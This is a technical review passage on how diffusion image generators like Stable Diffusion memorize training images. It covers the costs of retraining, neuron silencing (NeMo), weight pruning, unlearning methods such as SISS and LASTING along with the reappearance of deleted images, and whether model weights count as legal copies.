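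Retraining Stable Diffusion from random starting weights would create work for people who have built on it. The new weights would have no fixed correspondence to the old ones, even if the design stayed the same. Small add-on files that modify particular weights of Stable Diffusion v1 would therefore stop working properly, and people who made complete derived models would have to train them again.

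The computing for this need not be expensive. As a rough guide, if 500 makers each needed nine hours on one GPU, the total would be 4,500 hours, or $6,750 at $1.50 an hour. Persuading them all to do it would be harder, especially those who have lost their training images or moved on to other projects. Until they did, their users would have a reason to keep using the old weights, which are still in circulation.

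### Who can afford it

Retraining takes a great deal of time and computing, as Hintersdorf and colleagues object, but Stable Diffusion's backers still trained version 2 from scratch soon after version 1, using more computing than the first time. A company that could pay $600,000 for the original could also afford a replication at under $50,000. It could not make existing users switch, though, and many still preferred version 1.5 in 2024.

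The argument is stronger for people who build on somebody else's model, as GUARD points out. A small company might have $50,000, but it would also need the images and staff who know how to run the training. An individual could afford the computing for MicroDiT, but the resulting model is weaker and existing add-ons don't work with it.

Retraining is also a poor response to individual complaints. Suppose a photographer finds that a released model reproduces one of her pictures. Removing that picture would mean retraining the model from scratch, and the next complaint would require another full run. Even at $50,000 a run, few developers would do this more than occasionally. Cleaning the data makes most sense for a model that a developer is going to train anyway, because the only extra expense is the cleaning.

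Small models are now cheap enough to train that researchers need not limit tests of training-time fixes to about 10,000 images. At $1,890 a run, a team could train a model like MicroDiT on every combination of with or without duplicates and with or without a filter. The four runs would cost $7,560, plus preparation. Among 37 million images, a picture repeated 37 times would make up about one in a million, the same share as 2,000 copies among the two billion images used to train Stable Diffusion v1. That is far closer to real conditions than one in 600 or one in 800. The test would still be far smaller than Stable Diffusion's own training, but it would start from random weights, and the text encoder and padding could stay the same in all four runs.

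## Switching off the neurons that trigger a copied image

Retraining a model to resolve one photographer's complaint is slow and expensive. If the developer knows which prompt produces her picture, it may be quicker to find the few weights that trigger the copy, change them and publish the file again. The rest of the model stays the same, so existing add-ons should mostly keep working. In 2024, Hintersdorf and colleagues proposed NeMo, a method for doing this without further training.

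NeMo works on the value layers of cross-attention, which turn the text embedding into the values that each image location receives. Each output of such a layer is a neuron, and NeMo silences a neuron by setting it to zero.

### Silencing a neuron changes one column of the weights

The value matrix is $V = e_p W_V$, where $e_p$ has one row for each of the 77 text vectors. If $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_V$, then column $j$ of $V$ is

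$$V_{:,j} = e_p\,w_j$$

Column $j$ of $V$ holds the output of neuron $j$ for every text vector. If $w_j$, which is column $j$ of $W_V$, is zero, these outputs are zero for any prompt. No other column of $V$ depends on $w_j$, so the other neurons in the layer keep their outputs. Setting $w_j$ to zero before sampling therefore gives the same picture as silencing neuron $j$ during sampling.

In an invented example, there is a single text vector $(1, 2)$ and a weight matrix with the columns $(3, 1)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(1, 2)$. The three neurons give 5, 8 and 5. Setting the middle column to zero changes these values to 5, 0 and 5, just as silencing the middle neuron would.

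A developer can switch off the neurons once and save the change in the released file. It then works in any program that runs the weights and adds no time to sampling. By contrast, each user's software has to compute an optimised embedding again for every picture.

A column of $W_V$ in Stable Diffusion v1 has 768 weights, so silencing four neurons changes only 3,072 of the model's 890 million weights.

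Hintersdorf and colleagues chose the value layers after silencing whole layers one at a time on 100 memorized prompts. The network has 16 cross-attention layers. The value layers in its first half and middle influenced copying the most, and those in its second half had hardly any effect. Silencing some of the key layers also stopped copies, but the pictures often no longer matched the prompt. Keys are harder to edit cleanly because the softmax makes each attention share depend on all the scores. The team also silenced half the neurons in various convolutional layers, which process the picture itself. The model still produced copies, and the image quality fell.

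NeMo therefore searches only the value layers in the first half and the middle of the network. According to the NeMo paper, the neurons this search finds only trigger a copy, and other parts of the network carry it out. This fits a later result by Kowalczuk and colleagues, who could still get images out of pruned models by searching for text embeddings that produce them.

### How NeMo finds the neurons

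The search tries many combinations of neurons, so it needs a quick test of whether the model is still copying. NeMo uses only the first denoising step. For each of ten seeds, it subtracts the starting noise from the predicted noise:

$$\delta = \epsilon_\theta(x_T, T, e_p) - x_T$$

With a memorized prompt, these differences look alike and already resemble the final picture. NeMo measures this similarity with SSIM, a standard score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Hintersdorf and colleagues count a prompt as memorized if its score is above 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the mean for 50,000 ordinary LAION prompts.

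The search has two stages. The initial selection collects suspects:

1. Run the memorized prompt and record each neuron's activation $a$, the average size of its output over the text vectors.
2. Calculate $z = (a-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's activation on ordinary prompts.
3. Silence every neuron with a $z$ beyond 5 and measure the SSIM score again.
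4. If the score is still above 0.428, lower the limit on $z$ by 0.25 and also silence the most active neuron in each layer. Add one more per layer in each further round, until the score falls below 0.428.

Step 4 includes the extra neurons because some neurons' responses to ordinary prompts vary so much that even a very strong response doesn't look unusual.

The refinement stage then clears the suspects that don't matter:

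1. Switch all the suspects in one layer back on and keep the others off. If the score stays below the limit, leave that layer's neurons on. Repeat this for each layer.
2. Do the same with each remaining neuron individually. The neurons that are still off at the end are the ones to remove.

Refinement cut the median number of neurons that NeMo silenced from 26.5 to 4 for prompts that trigger verbatim copies, and from 674.5 to 21 for prompts that trigger template copies. The whole search took about 14 seconds for a verbatim prompt and 44 for a template prompt. It only runs the network forwards, so it needs much less memory than embedding optimisation.

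The refinement stage can select different neurons if it checks them in a different order. If either of two neurons could be left on but not both, NeMo switches back on whichever it checks first. Switching off the resulting small set is enough to stop the copy, but other sets may also work.

### How well it prevents verbatim copies

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested NeMo on version 1.4 with the usual 500 prompts, using different seeds for the search and the test. The table gives medians for the verbatim prompts. "Similarity between seeds" is the SSCD score for pairs of pictures from the same prompt, so a value near 1 means the model keeps making the same picture.

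| Method | SSCD with the training image | Similarity between seeds | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Random neurons silenced | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| NeMo | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Optimised embedding | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Attention scaling (Ren and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 1 random token | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 4 random tokens | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
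| 10 random tokens | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Among the sampling-time fixes, the optimised embedding suppresses copies better than NeMo, with a lower SSCD score, and attention scaling does about as well as NeMo. All three score so far below the usual thresholds that the differences hardly matter. NeMo's advantage is that a developer can save the result. Silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers left the copies almost unchanged, so the choice of neurons matters.

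A median of 0.09 means that half the scores were at or below that level. It doesn't show how bad the worst cases were, so it can hide failures.

The neurons also have to be almost completely off. When the team multiplied the neurons' outputs by 0.5 instead of zero, the median SSCD score was still 0.62. Multiplying by 0.25 brought it down to 0.20, and negative factors did no better than zero.

### Few neurons, shared between prompts

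A single neuron triggered the copied image for 28 of the verbatim prompts, and five or fewer neurons did so for two-thirds of all verbatim prompts. Some of these neurons trigger several images, so they do not each store one photograph. Neuron 25 in the first value layer affects prompts about people, and neuron 221 in the same layer affects several podcast covers. Together they account for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Two neurons in the third value layer trigger template copies of iPhone cases.

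Lian and colleagues later found some independent support for these locations. The attention heads that their method controlled most strongly, described in the section on attention, contained 61% of the neurons that NeMo had picked, and 77% of those in the first four layers. Version 1.4 has eight heads per layer, so three chosen at random from each layer would contain about 38%. The two methods agree more than chance would explain, but chance could account for much of the overlap.

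If a neuron responds to a whole class of pictures, silencing it might harm ordinary pictures of that class. To check, Hintersdorf and colleagues silenced up to 750 neurons at once, starting with those that NeMo had picked most often, and made pictures from the captions of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. FID and a related quality measure hardly changed. In a separate test on 500 ordinary prompts, the outputs of the affected attention layers stayed nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

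This is reassuring for general use, but it is weaker evidence about podcast covers or iPhone cases. COCO contains very few of these, so damage to them would barely change an average over thousands of everyday scenes.

The copying scores come from silencing a different set of neurons for each prompt, whereas the quality test was run with one large set silenced for all prompts. A published file can have only one set of weights, so it would need all the edits together. The quality test suggests that the model could tolerate this, but copying scores for that file would also be useful.

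### Where NeMo falls short

NeMo needs a prompt that is already known to be memorized. It can therefore help when a photographer complains and can show the prompt, but not with copied images that nobody has noticed. The SSIM score could help find more memorized prompts. As a detector, it had an AUC of 0.98 and caught 88% of memorized prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but a developer would still have to run it on a large number of captions.

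NeMo can also switch off many neurons unnecessarily when it wrongly flags an ordinary prompt as memorized. When Hintersdorf and colleagues ran it on 500 ordinary prompts, it correctly found no neurons to switch off for 442 of them. For the other 58, it picked a median of 62 neurons, far more than for a typical memorized prompt.

Template copies are harder to stop. Silencing five or fewer neurons was enough for about 30% of the template prompts, but around a third needed 50 or more. In rare cases, the copy remained even after NeMo silenced over 100 neurons.

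The scores for template prompts are also difficult to interpret. Hintersdorf and colleagues report a median SSCD score of 0.04 before any fix and 0.05 afterwards, so the score could not show an improvement. Lian and colleagues report an average of 0.43 before any fix, but they say they compared each output with the nearest training image, whereas Hintersdorf and colleagues used the one paired with the prompt. This may explain much of the difference, because a template prompt can produce an image similar to the one it is paired with.

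For template prompts, Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore compared the pictures from before and after silencing instead. The similarity score fell from 1.0 to 0.05. This shows that the picture changed a great deal, but a new background around the same copied object could also lower the score.

### Pruning single weights from ten known prompts

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, looked for the trigger instead in the feed-forward network that follows each cross-attention layer. This network has two layers, which process every image location separately. Their method prunes individual weights from the second layer, whereas NeMo removes whole columns.

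Their method borrows a score called Wanda from work on shrinking language models. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|H_j\|_2$$

where $H_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over a set of prompts. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is strong. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run about ten known memorized prompts, and separately the empty prompt, and compute both sets of scores.
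2. In each row of the weight matrix, take the 1% of weights with the highest scores for the memorized prompts.
3. Keep only those that score higher for the memorized prompts than for the empty prompt.
4. Combine the selections from a small number of early denoising steps and set those weights to zero.

Chavhan and colleagues made ten pruned models in this way, each from a different random set of ten prompts, and tested each model on the prompts they had not used to prune it. All ten copied less than the original, about as little as with the optimised embedding, and their FID on 30,000 COCO captions stayed close to the original model's. The selected weights also overlapped heavily between prompt sets, so the team concluded that memorized images share a small common region of the weights.

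This method only partly depends on knowing the prompt in advance, because using ten known prompts can reduce copying from hundreds of others. But the 500 prompts include large groups of similar captions, so a random ten will often include some that resemble the test prompts. This makes the test easier than finding an unrelated private photograph.

The comparison in step 3 also allows another explanation of the overlap. The size of the weight is the same in both scores and cancels out, so the step only checks whether the input is stronger with a memorized prompt than with no prompt. That might also be true of many ordinary prompts. Some of the shared weights may therefore handle text in general, whereas NeMo looks for neurons that behave unusually compared with ordinary prompts.

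In a separate experiment, Chavhan and colleagues fine-tuned version 1.5 on a small image collection in which they had repeated 100 pictures 50 times each. An extraction attack recovered eight of the 100 before pruning and none afterward. They also found less copying after pruning version 2.0.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconsciously Forget*, pruned FLUX, a newer image generator, without any known examples. They trained a mask to switch off as much of the network as possible while keeping the pictures for 256 neutral prompts close to the originals. At medium strength, the share of comic-character pictures that GPT-4o flagged as containing copyrighted content fell from 42.6% to 10.2%, while FID barely changed. Another model, LLaVA, still flagged 41.5%, down from 90.5%. The strongest setting raised FID from 32.0 to 38.9.

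This test looked at recognisable characters and celebrities, not copies of particular training images. The approach could also, in principle, remove harmless subjects that the 256 prompts don't require, because nothing in the training protects them.

### Partial copies survive

The evidence so far rests mostly on scores for whole pictures. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) also examines the foreground and background separately. Its software splits the generated picture and the training image into these two parts, compares the whole pictures and each part, and labels the result as a verbatim copy, a foreground copy, a background copy or no copy.

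The distinction matters because some parts of an image are more sensitive than others. A plain studio backdrop is rarely private, but the person in front of it may be the reason someone complains.

The team used version 1.4 to generate five pictures for each of the 500 prompts and compared every picture with the 498 training images they could still retrieve. They repeated this with NeMo, with Chavhan and colleagues' pruning, and with the fix by Wen and colleagues. Most of the methods removed over 90% of the verbatim copies and most of the background copies, but foreground copies persisted.

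NeMo's stopping rule probably contributes to this. The search ends when the first-step noise patterns, compared as a whole, are no longer similar. A copied face in a small part of the picture may not be enough to keep the similarity score above the threshold of 0.428. Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot always separate the memorized parts of a template from the rest.

Di and colleagues also found that one prompt can produce copies of several training images. When they generated 20 pictures per prompt, the pictures from a single prompt matched up to 17 different training images. Blocking one copy may therefore not stop the prompt from producing a related one. To address this, they sorted the prompts into 12 groups with similar wording and, for each prompt, silenced all the neurons that NeMo had found for its group. They call this version NeMo-C.

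Each method is scored on how it changes the pictures' labels. It gets 2 points for turning a verbatim copy into no copy, only 0.5 for turning one into a foreground copy, and loses points for creating new copies. The table gives the average score and two automatic ratings of image quality.

| Method | Mitigation score | Quality (Q-Align) | Quality (DB-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | – | 4.02 | 0.600 |
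| Wen and colleagues | 0.67 | 3.41 | 0.449 |
| NeMo | 0.74 | 3.63 | 0.587 |
| Chavhan and colleagues | 0.79 | 3.55 | 0.578 |
| NeMo-C | 0.83 | 3.52 | 0.586 |

NeMo-C has the highest mitigation score, but the lead is small and depends on how many points the team chose to give each change. It still produced some verbatim copies, and it only slightly reduced the tendency of one prompt to match many images.

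The quality ratings fell for every method, even though FID was stable in the earlier tests, which used different prompts. The ratings cover memorized prompts, for which the unedited model often returns somebody's professional photograph, and a newly generated picture will tend to look worse in comparison. In the extended version, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that weakening the neurons instead of silencing them improves quality but allows somewhat more copying. Much of the copying remained at half strength in Hintersdorf and colleagues' test, so the neurons probably need to be almost silenced to prevent it.

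Di and colleagues argue that SSCD can miss a copy when a small region differs, and they based their own measure on a variant of SSIM. Their results only partly support this argument. On 1,500 pictures they labelled by hand, SSCD was better than their measure at ranking template copies above pictures with no copying (AUC 0.992 against 0.962). But at the usual threshold of 0.5, SSCD classified only 66% of the pictures correctly, so the problem seems to lie more in the fixed threshold than in the score.

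Differences in the uncopied regions dilute any score for a whole picture. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, instead map where the copying occurs. They estimate how tightly the model constrains each point of the picture when given the prompt, then subtract the same estimate made without the prompt. This mostly removes a black background that any picture of the subject would have, while a copied face stands out. The method doesn't need the training image, so a developer could use it to look for copied foregrounds that remain after an edit. Kim and Lee tested it on the unedited versions 1.4 and 2.1.

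## Deleting images one after another from a trained model

Instead of switching off selected weights, a developer can fine-tune the network to remove a memorized image. Complaints about such images tend to arrive after the release, one at a time. Data-point unlearning is meant to handle these with a short round of fine-tuning that makes the model forget one training image and keep its other abilities. Ideally, the model then behaves as if the developer had retrained it from scratch without that image, which would take far more compute.

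Most earlier unlearning methods erase a concept, such as nudity or a painter's style, rather than individual images. If a photographer complains that a model reproduces her picture of a hippo, erasing hippos would remove far more than she asked for. Concept erasure also needs a word or class to target, and many methods need to know what the model should produce in place of the erased concept. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) introduces SISS (Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores), a method that needs only examples of the images to forget and the images to keep.

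### What SISS optimises

There are two obvious ways to fine-tune a model for this purpose, and both work badly. Further training on the remaining images changes the model very little near the deleted one. Training in reverse on the deleted image, so that its denoising loss rises, prevents the copy but soon ruins all the other pictures. SISS combines the two in one loss:

$$L_{\text{SISS}}(\theta)=L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)-w\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

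Here $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the average denoising loss on the images to keep, and $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the images to forget. Lowering the expression makes the network better at denoising the images to keep and worse at denoising the images to forget.

The weight $w$ balances forgetting against keeping. Without a limit, the forgetting term would dominate the update, because the loss on a single image can grow indefinitely. Alberti and colleagues therefore adjust $w$ so that the forgetting part of each update is about a tenth as large as the keeping part. They prove that an update with this limit still lowers $L_{\text{keep}}$ if the steps are small enough. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model forgets anything, so the evidence for forgetting comes from experiments.

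SISS computes both terms with a single run of the network, rather than the usual separate run for each group. It draws one noisy picture, half the time from an image to keep and half the time from an image to forget, and uses it in both terms. Each term gets a weight that depends on how likely its image was to produce that noisy picture. With an even split, neither weight can exceed 2, which helps keep training stable.

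### Deleting one image at a time

The first large test used a model that generates faces without a prompt and was trained on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of 30,000 celebrity portraits. Alberti and colleagues deleted six faces, each from a fresh copy of the model. To check whether a face was gone, they added noise to the original portrait, about a quarter of the way to pure noise, and had the model restore it. The SSCD score between the portrait and the restored version fell from 0.87 to 0.36, and FID did not get worse. Further training on the other faces left the score at 0.87. Training in reverse lowered it to 0.02, but FID rose from 30 to 334.

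This is an indirect test of copying, because the model starts from a noisy version of the portrait that was supposed to be deleted from it. A model never trained on the portrait might also restore much of it, but the test did not include one for comparison.

In a smaller experiment, Alberti and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits mixed with pictures of a T-shirt, and 0.74% of its outputs were T-shirts. After SISS, there were none in 30,720 samples. They also calculated how improbable the T-shirt was under the model, with higher values meaning less probable. The value was 1.00 before the deletion, 6.17 for a model retrained without the T-shirt, and 8.09 after SISS. They present this as an improvement on retraining, but if a retrained model is the standard, SISS made the T-shirt too improbable.

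Stable Diffusion was harder because a memorized prompt usually has only one matching training image, and SISS also needs a set of images to keep. The researchers generated 128 images from each prompt and automatically sorted them into copies to delete and other images to keep. Many prompts produced only copies, so the researchers added or removed a few characters by hand until the model sometimes produced something else. Adding two apostrophes was enough for a prompt about a mother's influence on a young hippo.

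Alberti and colleagues tested SISS on 45 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted a deletion as successful if none of 16 new pictures was a copy and an automatic quality rating stayed above a minimum. SISS succeeded on nearly 90% of the altered prompts, and much of the effect carried over to the original wording. They acknowledge that the manual editing step is an obstacle for a developer with many deletion requests. When Kowalczuk and colleagues applied SISS to 112 images that version 1.4 reproduces, they had to leave out nine because they could not assemble the two sets that the method needs.

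*ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the deleted image and trains the network to turn the result into one of the ten most similar remaining images, instead of training in reverse. Because these neighbours already look like the deleted image, the network's predictions need only a small correction. When ten CelebA-HQ faces were deleted separately, ReTrack had an SSCD score of 0.41, compared with 0.50 for SISS, with about the same FID.

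### Forgotten images that return

A developer who receives a second deletion request will normally start from the model from which the first image has already been deleted. Alberti and colleagues deleted 50 faces one after another this way and found that image quality held up, but did not report whether the first faces were still gone at the end.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted 300 faces from the CelebA-HQ model one after another. They tested each face twice, right after its own deletion and again after the last deletion. A face counted as forgotten if the SSCD score between the portrait and the model's restoration of it was below 0.7.

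Let $K$ be the number of deletions, $\theta_i$ the weights after deletion $i$, and $s_i(\theta)$ the score for face $i$ under weights $\theta$. The two main measures are

$$\text{final success}=\frac{\#\{i: s_i(\theta_K)<0.7\}}{K}$$

$$\text{final reappearance}=\frac{\#\{i: s_i(\theta_i)<0.7\ \text{and}\ s_i(\theta_K)\ge 0.7\}}{\#\{i: s_i(\theta_i)<0.7\}}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". Suppose a developer deletes ten faces. Nine are gone immediately and one deletion fails. By the end, two of the nine have come back, but the later updates happen to have removed the tenth. Eight faces are then gone, so final success is 8/10, or 80%. Final reappearance is 2/9, or 22%, because it covers only the faces that the model had once forgotten.

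The table gives averages over three runs with the same faces in the same order. EraseDiff trains the network to predict meaningless noise when given the deleted image. LASTING is the new method from Kim, Lee and colleagues.

| Method | Reappearance after 50 deletions | Reappearance after 300 | Final success after 300 | FID after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.00% | 7.93% | 91.67% | 21.8 |
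| ReTrack | 2.21% | 49.84% | 43.11% | 28.3 |
| EraseDiff | 12.30% | 53.89% | 45.44% | 135.0 |
| LASTING | 0.00% | 3.12% | 96.78% | 23.1 |

ReTrack looks about as reliable as SISS after 50 deletions, but after 300, the model again generates half the faces ReTrack had removed. The ordinary updates for later deletion requests brought these faces back, even though nobody reused the deleted portraits or tried to recover them.

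Reappearance rates depend heavily on which faces the developer deletes. After 200 deletions, the rates for three different sets of faces were 5.5%, 20.5% and 14.5% under SISS, and ranged from 7% to 41% under EraseDiff. LASTING stayed between 1% and 2.5%, so its lead over the other methods is more reliable than any single percentage in the table.

A check at the end also misses faces that returned for a while and disappeared again. In one run of 300 deletions with SISS, 29 of the 298 forgotten faces were back at the end, but another 41 had returned and disappeared before then. If the developer publishes a new version of the model after every deletion, people will download some of the versions in which a face has returned.

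### How LASTING works

Stronger deletion made reappearance more common. When Kim, Lee and colleagues gave SISS about as much computing time per face as LASTING uses, the average score immediately after deletion fell from 0.28 to 0.07, but reappearance after 300 deletions rose from 9.7% to 31%. Although this was a single run, it is a clear warning against judging a deletion by its score immediately afterwards.

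The team looked for a better predictor in the pictures immediately around the deleted one. They froze the model after each deletion and searched for tiny changes to the portrait, at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, that made it easier for the network to denoise. If $L_0$ is the denoising loss on the portrait and $L_{\min}$ the lowest loss the search finds nearby, the measure is

$$R=\frac{L_0-L_{\min}}{L_0}$$

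A loss that falls from 0.10 to 0.08 gives an $R$ of 0.2. A high $R$ means the network still handles an almost identical picture well, though it has become bad at the portrait itself. Faces with a high $R$ were more likely to return within the next 30 deletions. The relationship is moderate (AUC between 0.67 and 0.75 for the four methods tested), so many faces with a low $R$ returned too.

LASTING uses the same search during deletion. Each update runs as follows:

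1. Draw a time step and random noise.
2. Starting from the image to forget, change the pixels in eight small steps so that the denoising loss falls, staying within the limit of 4 brightness levels.
3. Carry out a normal SISS update with the changed picture in place of the original in the forgetting term. The keeping term stays the same.
4. Search again before the next update, because the weights have changed.

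SISS alone makes the network worse at one exact picture. LASTING repeatedly finds the nearby picture that the network still handles best and makes the network worse at that one.

The choice of neighbour matters. Over 200 deletions, the reappearance rate was 5.5% with plain SISS and 2.5% with LASTING. It rose to 24% when the team changed the pixels at random and to 37% when they searched for pictures that were harder to denoise. These results are better evidence for their explanation than the correlation because they come from an intervention. The search also lowered another unlearning method's reappearance rate from 34% to 4.5%.

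LASTING mostly prevents the worst cases. After 300 deletions, its average SSCD score was 0.40, hardly better than the 0.42 for SISS. Both averages had risen since the individual deletions as the faces gradually returned, but fewer faces crossed 0.7 under LASTING. A stricter threshold might therefore show a smaller advantage.

The search makes each deletion slower, at 960 seconds per face compared with 258 for SISS. For 300 faces, that comes to about 80 hours on one graphics card instead of 21.5. The results are also sensitive to the number of search steps. With one step, reappearance was 32%, far worse than with no search, and twelve steps did slightly worse than eight.

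### Thirty images in Stable Diffusion

Kim, Lee and colleagues then deleted 30 memorized images from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They built the two sets of pictures with the same procedure as Alberti and colleagues. They tested each image with its original prompt and an altered one, for 60 cases in total. A case counted as a success only if none of 16 generated pictures was a copy. Generating these pictures from pure noise is a more direct test than restoring a noisy portrait.

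| Method | Final success | Reappearance |
|---|---|---|
| SISS | 66.67% | 22.45% |
| ReTrack | 93.33% | 6.90% |
| EraseDiff | 61.67% | 31.25% |
| LASTING | 88.33% | 5.88% |

LASTING did much better than SISS, but ReTrack had the highest final success, in 56 of the 60 cases against LASTING's 53. Reappearance probably differed by only one case, three against four. On this evidence, a developer with a few dozen deletion requests has no reason to prefer LASTING to ReTrack.

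The ranking might change with more deletion requests. On the face model, ReTrack also did well after 50 deletions but got much worse between 200 and 300. Thirty images are too few to tell whether the same would happen in Stable Diffusion. LASTING may also have been at a disadvantage because the team used only one search step per update here. That setting had failed on faces, though with a different step size and a different kind of picture.

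The test gives little evidence of how much deletion harms the rest of the model. After each deletion, the team rated only pictures from the prompts for the image just deleted, so the ratings would not have shown any damage to pictures of unrelated subjects. All 30 images also came from prompts that reliably produce a full copy, so the results don't cover templates.

The 30 deletions together took five to six hours on one graphics card, or 10 to 12 minutes each. A developer would therefore have time to rerun every earlier memorized prompt before publishing a new version, and repeat any deletion that had failed. The developer could also collect requests and delete the images together, starting each time from the original weights. SISS allows for sets of images, but Kim, Lee and colleagues tested only one request at a time.

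### When users fine-tune the model

The developer can check a model after updating it, but users fine-tune released models too. Research on erased concepts suggests that such fine-tuning can undo an erasure even if the new pictures are unrelated to what was erased.

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) used four methods to erase van Gogh's style and golf balls from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then fine-tuned the models in ten stages, starting with subjects close to the erased concept and moving to more distant ones. One method had failed to remove golf balls, and in three of the seven successful erasures the concept returned. The paper describes this as a weakness that current methods share, but its results suggest that it depends heavily on the method. Both concepts returned with a method that changed weights throughout the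 network, and neither returned with one that adds small trained modules.

Aladawi and colleagues also tried to make an erasure more durable with about six minutes of extra training. This kept van Gogh's style from returning and delayed the return of golf balls in one of two cases. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that existing work on erasure mostly examines how well a concept disappears and what happens to other pictures, with little attention to the effects of later fine-tuning.

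This evidence concerns concepts, not single images. A photograph contains much more detail than a style, so fine-tuning on unrelated pictures may be less likely to bring all of it back. But each later deletion in the face experiment was a short round of fine-tuning, mostly on other people's portraits, and these deletions brought back specific faces. Ordinary fine-tuning could therefore plausibly bring back single images too. A developer could test for this before release by fine-tuning a repaired model on a few common subjects and rerunning the prompts that had produced memorized images.

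### Models built for exact deletion

SISS, ReTrack and LASTING all try to remove an image's influence after training has spread it through the weights. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoid this problem by training many separate diffusion models on overlapping parts of the data and averaging their predictions at every denoising step. To delete an image, the developer removes every model that was trained on it. The remaining models were never trained on the image, so its influence is completely gone without retraining.

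A code specifies which components are trained on each image. If there are four components and each image is assigned to two of them, there are six possible pairs. To delete the image assigned to components 1 and 2, the developer removes both. Every other image keeps at least one of its components, because no two images share the same pair.

Twenty components provide enough combinations for 184,756 images, and 34 would provide enough for the roughly two billion behind Stable Diffusion v1. But the developer has to choose this design before training, so it can't remove anything from the existing Stable Diffusion. The design is also expensive. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), which describes an earlier version, estimates that training and sampling could take 10 to 50 times the usual resources. At the lower price used earlier for Stable Diffusion 1.5, training would cost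 between $2.25 million and $11.25 million.

In MIT's news article about the research, *When AI art has no author*, Gifford calls the method "the first exact method for doing large-scale deletion efficiently". "Large-scale" here refers to the number of deletions tested separately. Dai and Gifford removed one image, person or artist at a time and restored the full set of components before removing the next. This design suits their purpose well, which was to find out how much a generated picture depends on any one part of the training data.

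This method is much less suited to a series of permanent deletions. With 34 components and each image assigned to 17, the first deletion removes half the model. A second, unrelated deletion removes about half of what remains, and after five only about one component is left. In the example with four components, deleting the image assigned to components 1 and 2 and then the image assigned to 3 and 4 leaves nothing. The developer could assign each image to only five components, but would then need about 190 in total.

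Exact deletion of one file also does little to reduce copying if a hundred near-duplicates remain under other codes. Dai and Gifford's method can treat a group of images as one unit, but the developer would have to find the duplicates before training. On their largest training set, of 162,770 images, picture quality was roughly comparable to that of a single model, but they did not test the method at anything near the scale of the LAION data.

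Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, propose a design that handles repeated deletion requests better. They keep a base model fixed and train one small add-on for each source, such as an artist's portfolio, using only that source's pictures. A rule chosen in advance sets how strongly each add-on affects the image generated for a given prompt. Deleting a source means discarding its add-on, which leaves the others unchanged. The result is identical to a model built the same way without that source, however many sources have already been deleted. Murata and colleagues point out that Dai and Gifford's ensemble doesn't meet that standard, because after a deletion it has fewer components than a newly trained ensemble would have.

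The guarantee covers only the add-ons. If the base model is Stable Diffusion v1.4, it still contains all the images it memorized, and removing one would require a method like SISS or ReTrack.

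## Whether a model that can reproduce an image contains a copy of it

The law partly determines how thorough a fix has to be. If only a generated picture can infringe copyright, a developer who reliably blocks the copies may have done enough. If the weights themselves are a copy of a photograph, everyone who downloads the file makes another copy, even if they never prompt the model for that image. Blocking outputs would not prevent those copies, so the developer would have to change the weights.

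### The argument that the weights are a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of that work under copyright law. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

They distinguish memorization from three things that people often confuse with it. Regurgitation means that the model generates a near-exact copy of a training image, whatever the user intended. Extraction means that a user deliberately makes it do so. Reconstruction means getting the copy out of the model by any method, including those that bypass normal image generation. An illustrator who types a caption and unknowingly receives somebody's photograph has encountered regurgitation, while a researcher who runs Webster's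 prompts to obtain the same photograph has extracted it. In both cases, the model had already memorized the photograph during training.

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the help of a machine. A disk that stores a model's weights could meet that definition even though nobody can see a photograph by looking at the numbers.

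The opposing view is that copying happens only when a user prompts the model. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI called the newspaper's prompts misuse. The economist Tyler Cowen compared the model to a toothpick. He said you can find any article in a toothpick if you measure exactly the right part of it and convert the number into letters. The text would then come from the choice of measurement rather than from the toothpick.

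This comparison doesn't fit Stable Diffusion's memorized prompts well. "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast" has 36 characters, whereas even the compressed form of a picture has 16,384 numbers. The prompt is far too short to specify the picture, and the starting noise hardly affects it, so the details must come from the weights. The evidence is in one way clearer than in the newspaper's case, because a caption contains no part of the photograph, while the prompts in that case included the opening words of the articles.

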